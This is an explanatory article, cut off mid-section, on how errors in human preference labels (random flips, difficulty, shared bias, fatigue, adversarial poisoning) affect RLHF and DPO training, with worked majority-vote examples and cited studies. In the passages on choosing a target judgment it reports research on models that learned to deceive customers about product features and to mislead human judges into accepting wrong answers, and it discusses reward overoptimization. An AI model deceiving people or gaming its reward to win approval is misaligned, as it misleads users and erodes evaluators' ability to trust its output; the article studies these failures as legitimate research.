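# How human preference labels go wrong, and why the kind of error matters

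## How preference labels are collected and used in training

A language model writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Training on a large body of text makes the model fluent but not good at answering questions, and nobody has written a formula for a good answer that a training program could use. However, people can usually tell which of two answers is better, even when they could not have written either. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these comparisons to train the model. Developers first collect preference labels, each recording which of two responses to the same prompt a person (the annotator) preferred. They use the labels to build a reward model, a second model that gives any response a numerical score. They then train the language model to write responses that score well. The method became widely known with the release of ChatGPT at the end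 of 2022.

In 2026, developers train models with human labels, preferences from another language model, and automatic checks where an answer is clearly right or wrong, as in much of mathematics and programming. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, revised November 2026) reports that the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, and that people remain essential on the hardest tasks and for establishing ground truth.

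### From a prompt to a recorded choice

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives one of the fuller public accounts of how preference labels are made. It describes the training of InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. For each prompt, such as a customer's request for a short story in which a bear befriends a seal at the beach, the team sampled several responses and asked a contractor to rank between four and nine of them. Every pair of ranked responses became a label, so four responses gave six labels and nine gave 36. This saves a lot of reading, but it also means that mistakes come in groups. A contractor who accidentally puts the best of nine responses last produces eight wrong labels.

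The contractor did not write the prompt, so they have to guess what its author wanted. OpenAI asked contractors to infer the intent and to skip very unclear requests. When aims conflicted, it told them to put helpfulness to the user first in labeling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Someone who followed both sets of instructions could therefore correctly pick one response to a harmful request for training and the other for evaluation.

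OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance platform Upwork and the data company Scale AI, chose them with a screening test, and answered their questions in a shared chat room. More than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions contributed to *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a later public dataset from the chip maker Nvidia. Developers mostly buy such work from vendors. Lambert says a smaller contract costs about half a million dollars and might run for six weeks with weekly deliveries, and the buyer expects to throw away a larger share of the early batches because of quality problems. Buyers have to book work that needs specialist knowledge, such as mathematical reasoning or code, weeks ahead.

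Ordinary users give labels too. ChatGPT has shown people two responses and asked which they prefer. Arena, a public website for comparing models, does the same but also allows ties. Lambert reproduces a pair that ChatGPT once showed him, in which the responses were so similar in content that OpenAI would have learned very little from either choice. Many products offer only a thumbs up or thumbs down under a single response. These ratings don't compare responses, so developers need a different training method to use them directly.

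### What the record leaves out

Training data leaves out much of what happened on the annotator's screen. An entry usually contains a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. This format doesn't record which response appeared first unless the collector saves the order in a separate field. Strength of preference is often lost too. In its early work on RLHF, Anthropic asked annotators to rate each pair on an eight-point scale, from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other, but reduced each rating to a binary choice before fitting the reward model. Lambert notes that other developers do the same. Slight and strong preferences then count equally. Meta was an exception with Llama 2, using the recorded strength to require a larger score gap for clearer preferences.

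Information about the annotator is even less complete. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) asked whether working conditions change what annotators choose, and what data researchers could use to check. Timestamps are often available, but annotator identities are available only sometimes. Time on task, breaks, workload and the material an annotator saw earlier are usually missing.

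Annotators for *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), an earlier Nvidia dataset, also wrote justifications for their choices. About 90% of these mentioned qualities such as helpfulness or correctness, and only 5.9% mentioned style, which the researchers took as a sign that their guidance had worked. But a justification shows only what the annotator thought worth mentioning, and something else may have influenced the choice. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, the researchers asked three to five people to judge each pair, dropped pairs that anyone had marked as having no valid response, and kept the three judgments that agreed most. Such filtering removes some mistakes, but it also makes the remaining labels look more unanimous than the annotators were.

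Most commercial preference data never becomes public. As of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model whose developers have released all of its human preference data along with the methods they used to collect it. Research on label errors therefore relies on a few public datasets, which may not resemble the data the largest developers use.

### The Bradley-Terry model

To get from choices to scores, developers need an assumption about how scores give rise to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. Each response has a hidden score $r$, and the chance that an annotator prefers response A to response B is

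$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The symbol σ stands for the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A gap of 1 between the scores gives about 73%, and a gap of 2.2 gives about 90%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change the probabilities.

The formula treats the annotator's choice as partly random. We can derive it by assuming that each response's score receives a random bump when the annotator judges it, and that the annotator picks the response with the higher total. If the bumps follow a Gumbel distribution, this gives exactly the logistic curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, divide the score gap by a noise scale that sets the amount of randomness. For a 2.2-point gap, doubling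 that scale lowers the probability that the annotator picks the higher-scored response from 90% to 75%.

A surprising label isn't necessarily an error. Across a thousand pairs with a true gap of 2.2, the Bradley-Terry model predicts about a hundred labels for the lower-scoring response, and across a thousand evenly matched pairs it predicts an even split. An auditor who relabeled those choices as mistakes would lose information, because the split shows how close a pair is. Labels become a problem when they depart from the predicted split, for example if 300 of the thousand labels at a gap of 2.2 favor the lower-scoring response, or when the departures correlate with something like the length of the answer.

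That 90% is also ambiguous, because it could mean that every annotator picks B one time in ten, or that nine annotators in ten always pick A and the tenth always picks B. Both produce the same totals, so a dataset must include annotator identities to show which one occurred. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) treats labels as samples from the preferences of a population in which each annotator may have their own way of scoring responses.

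### Training on the labels

A reward model is usually a language model whose final layer puts out a single number in place of a prediction about the next word. Developers fit it by maximum likelihood, which means adjusting it until the labels in the dataset become as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry formula. For a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ to a prompt $x$, the quantity to minimize is

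$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

averaged over all labels. The arithmetic of this loss matters for everything that follows. Suppose the reward model currently puts A ahead of B by 2.2. A label for A pulls the gap wider with a force of about 0.1, and a label for B pulls the other way with a force of about 0.9. Nine labels for A therefore exactly balance one for B, which is why the fitted gap settles at 2.2 when 90% of labels favor A. The same rule gives a wrong label on a clear pair nine times the pull of a correct one. Real datasets rarely hold ten labels for one pair, so in practice the balancing happens across many similar pairs, and the reward model has to generalize from them.

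Then comes the reinforcement learning. The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

$$\text{average reward} \;-\; \beta \cdot \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $\pi$ is the language model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of it from before this stage. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much the probabilities the two models assign to text differ, and β sets how heavily that difference is penalized. The reward model learned from responses that resemble the starting model's, so its scores become less trustworthy as the language model's responses become less like those.

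Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to drop the separate reward model. The penalized objective has an exact solution: take the starting model's probability for each response, multiply it by $e^{r/\beta}$, and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. Running this backwards gives the score that any language model implies, namely $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Since the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two responses to the same prompt, the extra term cancels. What remains is the loss for direct preference optimization (DPO), again averaged over labels:

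$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big), \qquad s(y) = \beta \log\big(\pi(y \mid x) \,/\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

Direct preference optimization (DPO) measures how much likelier the language model has become to write each response since training began, and raises that figure for the chosen response relative to the rejected one. The adjustment is strongest on pairs where the model's implied scores contradict the label. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weighting could make the model's output degenerate. As in reward model training, the weighting also means that a wrong label on a pair the language model already ranks correctly has a strong effect, larger than a correct label would have.

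### Why optimization makes errors matter more

A reward model that is right about most pairs can still cause problems, because training favors the responses that score highest instead of drawing responses at random. A response can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and training makes both kinds more frequent. Lambert gives the examples of long, confident answers that score well without being more helpful, and of rare words that happen to raise the score when the language model repeats them.

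Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Having people judge every stage of training would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of human judges and called its scores "gold". They trained smaller reward models on 100,000 pairs labeled by the large one, then optimized against the smaller models. The gold score rose and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising. For one optimization method, which samples many responses and keeps the one with the highest score, the gold score followed the curve $ad - bd^2$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence and $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the reward model. On this curve, the improvement falls back to zero when $d$ reaches twice the value at which the gold score peaks.

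Every label in this experiment was correct, because the gold model always marked the response it scored higher as preferred. The damage came entirely from what the smaller models failed to learn from limited data, and wrong labels add to that damage.

The effect of errors on training depends on the kind of error. Gao and colleagues analyze the mildest case, in which the reward model's score equals true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise. Choosing high scores then means choosing partly for noise, and the share of the apparent gain that is real equals the variance of quality divided by the sum of the variances of quality and noise. If the two variances are equal, a response that scores four points above average is on average two points better. True quality still rises with the score, so this kind of noise cannot explain the fall in true quality that they observed. An error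 that tracks a feature the language model can easily produce is more dangerous, because training can keep increasing that feature after it has stopped improving the answer.

The KL penalty limits the damage but does not correct the reward model's errors. In the same experiments, it worked much like stopping training early. It did not measurably improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting model, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same rise and fall in DPO and other methods that have no separate reward model.

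Collecting more labels improves results slowly. Aouad and colleagues show that the best achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence the developer allows. When the number of labels is the limit, going from ten thousand to a million raises the achievable gain by only about 22%, and allowing more divergence without adding labels risks over-optimization. Their experiments used up to 300,000 comparisons from a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters, and the formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. It also held when they drew the labels at random according to the Bradley-Terry model.

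That last result is encouraging about the randomness that the Bradley-Terry model already describes, but we can infer little from it about annotators who are tired or who share a bias toward long answers. In both this experiment and the one by Gao and colleagues, the model that gives the labels also defines what counts as a good response, so any bias it has is treated as correct.

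## What makes one kind of label error different from another

### What counts as wrong

A label is wrong if it differs from the target judgment, which is the judgment the developer wanted it to record. There are at least three candidates for this target. It could be what the annotator would say given enough time and attention to reflect, but no new information. It could be what most people would say about the same pair. Or it could be which response is in fact better, for example because its proof is correct or its medical advice is safe. These targets usually agree on easy pairs, but when they differ, a label can be right by one and wrong by another.

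In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied chatbots that advise customers. In one example, a customer wants a television with 8K resolution, but none of those on sale has it. One chatbot claims that two of them do, while another admits that none does. The customer can't see the specifications, so they have good reason to prefer the encouraging answer. More thought wouldn't change that choice, since nothing the customer knows counts against it, and most shoppers would probably choose the same way. But the encouraging answer is worse. Liang and colleagues score a purchase that lacks the required feature at −1 and no purchase at 0, so a customer who hears the truth and buys nothing scores one point higher than one who is misled into buying.

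In one study, researchers used a large language model to simulate the customer and trained smaller models on its preferences. When the simulated customer judged the chatbot right after the conversation, satisfaction rose during training while the real value of the purchases fell below zero. When the simulated customer was shown a simulated outcome before judging, both satisfaction and real value rose.

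Real users make similar choices. *Search Arena* (2025) analyzes votes on AI systems that search the web and finds that answers with more citations tend to win. Irrelevant citations were associated with preference almost as strongly as citations that supported the claim they accompanied (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29). Training can widen the gap between approval and correctness. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answer was correct. After the model was trained with RLHF, people's rate of accepting wrong answers was 24.1% higher on reading-comprehension questions and 18.3% higher on programming problems, although the model had not improved at either task.

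The annotator's own view can also differ from the majority's. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) asked four annotators to label whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and to explain each label. At least a month later, the same four judged all 1,933 explained labels, with the names removed. They upheld 88.6% of their own labels, while at least two of the other three annotators upheld 82.8%. In one item, the first sentence was that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and the second was that they can cost as much as $5. One annotator called this a contradiction but later rejected that label, while two of the other three accepted it. The annotator was right to reject it, because a low minimum price does not limit the maximum.

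The choice of target even changes what seems to cause the errors. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, analyzed this dataset twice. When they counted departures from the consensus as errors, error rates varied more between items than between annotators (standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.30 on a log-odds scale), and the odds of an error were about nine times as high on ambiguous items. When they counted only labels that annotators later rejected themselves, the standard deviation fell to 0.05 between items and rose to 1.19 between annotators. Four annotators are too few for a precise figure, and the ninefold result is partly circular because the measure of ambiguity came from the labels themselves. Still, the choice of target would determine whether a developer looked for ambiguous items or unreliable annotators.

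An annotator's considered view may also be less stable than it sounds. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose between AI responses and then explain their choices. In 200 cases, the explanation page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants noticed only 9% of these swaps, and some wrote detailed praise for the rejected response. This suggests that asking annotators to reconsider will sometimes produce a new judgment instead of recovering the old one. It doesn't prove that the original choices were baseless, because participants could no longer see the two responses side by side and may have forgotten which one they had chosen.

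The developer has to decide what the labels should capture. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021) distinguishes descriptive annotation, which records each annotator's own belief, from prescriptive annotation, in which every annotator applies one belief set by the guidelines. An unusual but sincere choice is an error only under the prescriptive approach. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) avoids the word "disagreement" for sincere differences between annotators because it implies that their views cannot all be right.

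### What the chance of an error depends on

Once the developer has fixed a target, let $y^*$ be the label that the target judgment would give. The probability that the recorded label $y$ is wrong can then depend on five things:

$$P(y \neq y^*) = e(x, a, t, c, g)$$

Here $x$ is the pair, meaning the prompt and both responses, and $a$ is the annotator. The moment $t$ covers how long the annotator has been working and what they have just read. The context $c$ covers the wording of the question, the order of the responses, the rating scale and the occasion. If an adversary is involved, $g$ is what they want the trained model to do.

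The nearest precedent is *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023), which models feedback as a function of what the annotator sees, who the annotator is, and the context. The paper stresses that what the annotator sees may leave out part of the truth, as with the television specifications. Its formula has no separate term for an adversary.

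We can define each kind of error by the terms that matter for it:

- A random flip has the same probability ε for every label, whatever the pair, annotator, moment or context. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, call data with such errors ε-mislabeled.
- A difficulty-dependent error varies with $x$. In Im and Li's version, the chance of picking the worse response is $1/(1+e^{\Delta/\omega})$, where Δ is the true gap between the scores and ω sets the annotator's uncertainty. With ω at 1, this rises to about 38% when the gap is only 0.5, but it never exceeds 50%.
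- A shared bias also varies with $x$, but through a feature that pushes many annotators the same way, so the error can exceed 50%. Suppose the better response leads by 1 point, but annotators unknowingly give its longer rival a bonus of 1.5. About 62% of them will pick the worse response.
- Context-dependent inconsistency varies with $c$. The same annotator gives different answers to the same question when its wording, order, scale or occasion changes.
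- Fatigue makes the error vary with $t$, and usually with $a$ as well, because some people tire faster than others.
- A poisoned label depends on $g$. Someone chooses which labels to set or alter, and can take everything else into account when choosing.

Im and Li's formula for difficulty is the Bradley-Terry model with an adjustable noise scale, so a label that is surprising under the formula is an error only if the developer wants each label to identify the better response. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) points out that most methods for learning from noisy labels assume uniform error rates, but complex or ambiguous prompts typically produce more disagreement in preference data.

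A non-attitude, an answer from someone who has no opinion on the question, fits this scheme awkwardly. The person has no considered view for the label to misreport, so the label can only be wrong when judged against one of the other targets. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) place such answers at the "no signal" end of a spectrum that runs to genuine preferences.

Fatigue is a cause, while the other terms describe patterns of error (poisoning is a pattern that somebody chose), so one label can belong to two categories. A tired annotator who clicks at random adds something close to random flips. If they always click the response on the left, their errors depend on the order of the responses. If they stop reading and pick whichever response looks longer, they may add to a bias that rested colleagues share. An auditor who learns that an annotator was tired still doesn't know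 which pattern the errors follow.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk work out when the annotator's state matters for training. They let the hidden scores in the Bradley-Terry model depend on that state, so the reward model learns from an average over the states in which people worked. More labels will reduce the state's effects if those effects are independent across people and times and center on the stable preference. But the effect of a common state that pushes judgments in one direction remains after averaging, even when annotators' states are independent. Correlation between annotators is a further problem because each new label then adds less information.

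Chew and colleagues use a simpler model that adds up the item's difficulty, the annotator's lasting tendencies, and passing conditions such as distraction, then converts the sum into the probability of a correct label. This makes it possible to estimate each part from real data. But a plain sum can't describe an annotator who becomes careless only on long answers late in the day, because that error depends on the pair and the moment together.

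### The same error rate with different patterns

Take 1,000 pairs for which the target judgment has a definite answer, with five labels for each pair. Of the 5,000 labels, 1,000 are wrong, or 20%. The developer keeps whichever answer at least three of the five annotators gave. If every label on a pair is wrong with probability $e$, independently of the other four, the majority is wrong with probability

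$$M(e) = 10e^3(1-e)^2 + 5e^4(1-e) + e^5$$

The terms cover exactly three, four and five wrong labels, and the 10 and the 5 count the ways to choose which annotators are wrong.

For random flips, $e$ is 0.2 everywhere. This gives 0.0512 + 0.0064 + 0.0003 = 0.0579, so we expect the majority to be wrong on about 58 pairs.

For fatigue, suppose that all five annotators judge the pairs in the same order. Their error rate is 10% on the first half, when they are fresh, and 30% on the second, when they are tired. Their errors are otherwise independent. Since $M(0.1)$ is 0.0086 and $M(0.3)$ is 0.1631, the first half contributes about 4 wrong majorities and the second about 82, for a total of 86.

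Now suppose that annotators have a 40% error rate on half the pairs because the wording is confusing, and make no errors on the rest because the wording is clear. All five annotators see the same wording for a given pair, and given that wording, their errors are again independent. $M(0.4)$ is 0.3174, so about 159 of the 500 confusingly worded pairs end up with the wrong label.

A shared bias could also produce 1,000 wrong labels. Suppose five annotators label the same 1,000 pairs of responses, and all five choose the longer but worse response on 200 pairs and make no other mistakes. The majority label is then wrong on all 200 pairs. Checking agreement between the annotators won't reveal the problem, because they agree on every pair.

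An adversary who can alter any 1,000 labels does the most damage. If all the other labels are correct and the adversary knows the right answers, three flips are enough to overturn a pair, so the adversary can overturn 333 pairs.

The expected number of wrong majorities rises from 58 to 86 to 159 because $M$ curves upward for error rates below one half. Doubling the error rate from 20% to 40% makes a wrong majority more than five times as likely, so concentrating errors on some pairs adds more wrong majorities there than it removes from the others. The fatigue result therefore depends on the order in which annotators see the pairs. If each annotator saw them in their own random order, tired and fresh judgments would mix on every pair, and the expected number would fall to about 58 without any annotator becoming more accurate. Assigning the confusing wording separately and at random to each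 annotator would have the same effect.

Buying more labels also helps much more with some kinds of error than with others. If the developer collects eleven labels per pair and 20% are still wrong, the same calculation gives:

| How the errors arise | Wrong majorities with 5 labels per pair | Wrong majorities with 11 labels per pair |
|---|---:|---:|
| Random flips, 20% on every pair | 58 | 12 |
| Fatigue, 10% on half the pairs and 30% on the rest | 86 | 39 |
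| Wording, 40% on half the pairs and none on the rest | 159 | 123 |
| Bias that all annotators share on 200 pairs | 200 | 200 |
| Adversary who chooses which labels to flip | 333 | 366 |

The adversary does slightly better with eleven labels per pair than with five, because overturning a pair takes six flips out of eleven, a smaller share than three out of five. This assumes the adversary still controls 20% of the labels. If they instead had a fixed budget of 1,000 flips, they could overturn only 166 pairs.

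### When majority voting fails

The improvement for random flips is an instance of Condorcet's jury theorem. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) states the theorem for voters who choose between two options, act independently, and are equally competent and more often right than wrong. Under these conditions, the majority of an odd-sized group is more likely to be right as the group grows, and the probability approaches 100%. If individual voters are wrong more often than right, the majority is wrong even more often than they are. When each voter has a 60% error rate, the majority in a group of five is wrong about 68% of the time, and in a group of eleven about 75%.

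Shared causes of error break the independence assumption, but they don't always prevent the vote from reaching the right answer. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that, as the number of voters grows, the chance of a wrong majority approaches the chance that the shared cause pushes individual accuracy below one half. In the wording example, annotators are still right 60% of the time on the badly worded pairs, so with enough labels the majority would be right on nearly all of them, though even 101 labels per pair would leave about 10 wrong majorities. In the shared-bias example, annotators are always wrong on 200 pairs, so the majority will be wrong on those pairs no matter how many labels are collected.

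*Odds Law* also gives an effective number of voters, $n/(1+(n-1)\gamma)$, where $n$ is the actual number and $\gamma$ is the correlation between two annotators' errors on the same pair. For the five annotators in the example, this is 5 with random flips, 4 with fatigue, 2.5 with confusing wording and 1 with the shared bias. It measures how tightly the vote share clusters around its average, so it doesn't directly give the number of wrong majorities. With confusing wording, for example, it never exceeds 4 however many annotators vote, yet wrong majorities still become rarer as more vote.

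Replacing people with AI judges doesn't remove this limit. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives the same kind of limit for language models that judge preference pairs, assuming that any two judges' errors are equally correlated. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measures the loss by comparing the accuracy of a panel of language models with that of a simulated panel in which each judge keeps its own error pattern but votes independently. The simulation allows for some items being harder for every judge, so the remaining gap reflects mistakes that the judges share for other reasons. The paper finds that nine judges were worth about two independent ones.

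An adversary who controls only one of the five annotators is harder to classify. They can give the wrong answer on all 1,000 pairs, which again makes 20% of the labels wrong, but whenever the other four annotators are right, they outvote the adversary four to one. We therefore learn little from the number of poisoned labels until we know where the adversary can place them.

This protection weakens once the honest annotators make mistakes. Suppose the other four each err independently on 10% of pairs. The hostile annotator then gets a wrong majority whenever at least two of them err, which happens on about 52 pairs. If the fifth annotator were honest and had the same 10% error rate, the majority would be wrong on only about 9 pairs. If the developer had instead collected only one label per pair and split the pairs equally among the five annotators, the hostile annotator would have decided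 200 pairs alone.

When each pair has only one label, the developer can't take a vote among labels, but it still matters which pairs are mislabeled. Wu swapped 30% of the labels before training reward models, choosing the pairs with the largest score gaps in one condition and those with the smallest in another. Errors on the large-gap pairs left the reward signal largely intact, while the same number of errors on the small-gap pairs nearly destroyed it.

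### Earlier ways of sorting the errors

For *B-Pref*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) built simulated annotators to test methods that train simulated robots from preferences. A known formula scores the robots' movements, so the researchers can tell which labels are wrong. They started with an annotator that always picks the higher-scoring clip, then changed one thing at a time. One variant chooses according to the Bradley-Terry model, and another flips 10% of its answers. A third skips pairs in which neither clip is good enough, and a fourth calls two clips equal when their scores are close. The last gives more weight to the end of a clip, so a moment ten steps before the end counts about 35% as much as the final one.

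The two training methods that Lee and colleagues tested often did poorly with the Bradley-Terry annotator and the annotator that randomly flips answers. On a difficult task with a four-legged robot, an annotator that skipped some pairs was more useful than one that chose correctly on all of them. *B-Pref* covers random flips and difficulty well, and it includes one consistent bias, in the annotator that gives too much weight to the ending. But each experiment uses a single simulated annotator that never tires and has no hostile aim, so it can't show what happens when several people make the same mistake.

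Casper and colleagues sort a much wider range of problems into "tractable" ones, which better practice could address within RLHF, and "fundamental" ones, which need a different method to solve fully. They class careless mistakes and malicious annotators as tractable, and tasks too hard for people to judge and responses that mislead people as fundamental. These categories are useful for deciding where to invest but less useful for predicting damage, because careless mistakes include both independent slips and errors that annotators share, such as a preference for evasive answers. In the worked example, independent slips leave 58 wrong pairs and shared errors leave 200.

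Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, sort votes on Arena (then called Chatbot Arena) by the voter's motive. Apathetic voters have no incentive to take care and may choose at random. Adversarial voters want to promote a particular model. Arbitrary votes come from people who do their best on a question with no clear answer. A sincere voter who reliably favors longer answers doesn't fit any of these descriptions well. Zhao and colleagues warn that apathetic and arbitrary votes are often impossible to tell apart, but they argue against treating arbitrary votes as noise, since an even split on a question can be evidence that two models handle it about equally well.

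## Random flips and errors that depend on difficulty

With a flip rate ε of 0.2, an annotator picks the worse response 20% of the time, however clear the pair. In the datasets that Im and Li call ω-uncertain, errors depend on difficulty, so annotators make far fewer mistakes on clear pairs. When ω is 1, the error rate falls to 10% at a gap of 2.2 and 2% at a gap of 4. Frequent mistakes on clear pairs are therefore a sign of random flips, because uncertainty alone rarely produces them.

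### What flips do to the scores

Let $p$ be the probability that an annotator prefers A to B before any flipping. The recorded label favors A if the annotator preferred A and the label survived, or if the annotator preferred B and the label flipped. The observed probability is therefore

$$q = (1-\varepsilon)p + \varepsilon(1-p) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)p$$

Suppose each label is flipped with probability $\varepsilon$. If a fraction $p$ of people prefer a response, the expected fraction of labels favoring it is $q = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)p$. When $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, a true preference of 90% shows up as 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9, or 74%. Subtracting one half from both sides of the formula gives $q - \tfrac12 = (1-2\varepsilon)(p - \tfrac12)$. As long as $\varepsilon$ is below one half, $q$ stays on the same side of 50% as $p$, so with enough labels we can still tell which response people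 prefer. At one half the labels carry no information, and above it most labels are expected to favor the response people like less.

The answers stay in the same order, but the gaps between their scores shrink. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, 90% corresponds to a gap of 2.2 and 74% to a gap of 1.05. Large gaps shrink proportionally more than small ones. A gap of 0.5 becomes 0.30, while a gap of 4 becomes 1.32. However clear a pair is, no more than 80% of its labels will agree on average, which caps the observed gap at 1.39 and makes a disastrous answer look only a little worse than a mediocre one.

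A larger ω shrinks every gap by the same factor, which is easier to repair because the language model's training depends on the reward only through $r/\beta$. If doubling ω has halved all the scores, the developer can compensate by halving β. No single adjustment undoes random flips, and flipped data don't fit the Bradley-Terry model. In that model, if A leads B by 2 and B leads C by 2, then A leads C by 4. After 20% flips, the observed gaps are 0.99, 0.99 and 1.32, but the first two add up to 1.98. The reward model can't match all three gaps, so the scores it learns depend on which pairs the developer happened to collect.

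### How many labels it takes to compensate

Suppose annotators prefer A to B 60% of the time and the developer wants to know which response is ahead. Randomly flipping 20% of the labels cuts A's lead over an even split from 10 percentage points to 6. To shrink the random error in the observed percentage by the same proportion, the developer needs about 2.8 times as many labels (1/0.6²), because that error falls with the square root of the number of labels. For a flip rate of $\varepsilon$, the multiple is $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$. It is higher on clear pairs, where flips add randomness to labels that had little, but those pairs need few labels to begin with.

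In *Provably Robust DPO*, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) derive the same multiple for the amount of training data. They compare DPO on clean labels with a corrected version of DPO on flipped labels. The result assumes a simplified language model, a known flip rate, and a starting model whose responses are varied enough to learn from.

| Flip rate | A 90% preference appears as | Labels needed, compared with clean data | Clean labels that 100,000 flipped ones are worth |
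|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 90% | 1 | 100,000 |
| 10% | 82% | 1.6 | 64,000 |
| 20% | 74% | 2.8 | 36,000 |
| 30% | 66% | 6.3 | 16,000 |
| 40% | 58% | 25 | 4,000 |
| 45% | 54% | 100 | 1,000 |

Since extra labels bring diminishing returns, we expect training to tolerate the first 10 or 20 points of noise quite well and then get worse quickly.

### What happens when researchers add noise

An early experiment found roughly this pattern. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, used DPO to train a 770-million-parameter model, tiny by 2026 standards, to summarize Reddit posts and give helpful replies in conversation. They used "gold" scores from a larger reward model to define the correct labels and judge the results. They introduced errors into up to 50% of the labels and measured how often the trained model's response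 beat the starting model's.

When the error rate was below 30%, raising it by 10 points lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower the win rate by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at 45% errors, where the win rate stayed above one half, but it did harm at 50%.

Gao, Alon and Metzler produced errors in three ways: by flipping labels at random, by sampling choices from the Bradley-Terry model, and by adding normally distributed errors to the gold scores. At equal error rates, all three did similar damage. In Wu's experiment, by contrast, it mattered a great deal which pairs had wrong labels, but Wu reversed every label in the chosen group. In Gao, Alon and Metzler's 2024 experiment, no pair had more than a 50% chance of being mislabeled, so the labels never systematically favored the worse response.

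The kind of error did affect whether it helped to drop pairs whose gold scores were close together. When the errors came from the Bradley-Terry model or from noisy scores, results improved consistently even after the researchers had dropped more than half of the data, because those errors are concentrated in close pairs. This filtering did not help with random flips, because the remaining pairs had the same flip rate as before. Filtering was also easier in the experiment than it would be in practice, where developers have no gold scores and must estimate the gaps. A stronger KL penalty generally did not help, and more dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) made results worse.

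Im and Li prove that, under certain conditions, a model trained on noisy labels very probably ranks almost all new pairs correctly. In their setup, each prompt has a correct answer one token long, and the model's internal representations of the prompts form two clusters, one for each answer. Training runs for a limited number of steps, as it usually does in practice. The theorem requires at least 25 examples, representations with at least 64 dimensions, and clusters that point in sufficiently different directions. The flip rate must also be below one half by a margin that shrinks as the number of examples $N$ grows, roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{\log N / N}$.

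The bound on the remaining error is $c\,\exp\!\big(-d\gamma^2/(5(2+\gamma))\big)$, where $c$ is a constant, $d$ is the number of dimensions and $\gamma$ measures how tightly packed each cluster is. The bound doesn't depend on the flip rate $\varepsilon$, so more noise doesn't weaken the guarantee below the threshold. But with loose clusters, the number of examples needed to stay below the threshold grows at least as fast as $1/(\gamma^2(1-2\varepsilon)^2)$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Close to a flip rate of one half, the error rises almost linearly toward 50%. The margin contains an unspecified constant, so a developer can't use the theorem to calculate a safe flip rate.

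Their experiments fit this picture. They trained Llama-3.1-8B with DPO and two related methods on statements about personality traits, flipping up to 50% of the labels. Accuracy held up at higher flip rates for "willingness to make acausal trades" than for "desire to remove safety precautions". The first dataset's two kinds of statement are much farther apart in the model's representation (a distance of 18.3, against 5.1 for the second). Separation also depends on the model, so the same dataset can be more robust to flips with one model than with another. A smaller Llama model separated both datasets less well and was the least robust to noise, while an instruction-tuned version of the 8-billion-parameter model separated them best and was the most robust.

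The theorem carries over to ω-uncertain labels with small adjustments. Im and Li also expect it to hold when the flip rate varies between examples, with the average rate in place of ε. That extension may not hold when errors are concentrated in one type of prompt. If 5% of prompts belong to a recognizable type and annotators get 90% of those wrong, the average error rate is only 4.5%, but the model can still learn the wrong answer for the whole type. The theorem also concerns how well a model ranks pairs, not how good its own responses are.

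### Correcting for a known flip rate

Write $\ell(A \succ B)$ for the usual loss on a label that prefers A to B. The oldest correction is label smoothing, known in this setting as conservative DPO. It treats each label as mostly right and slightly wrong:

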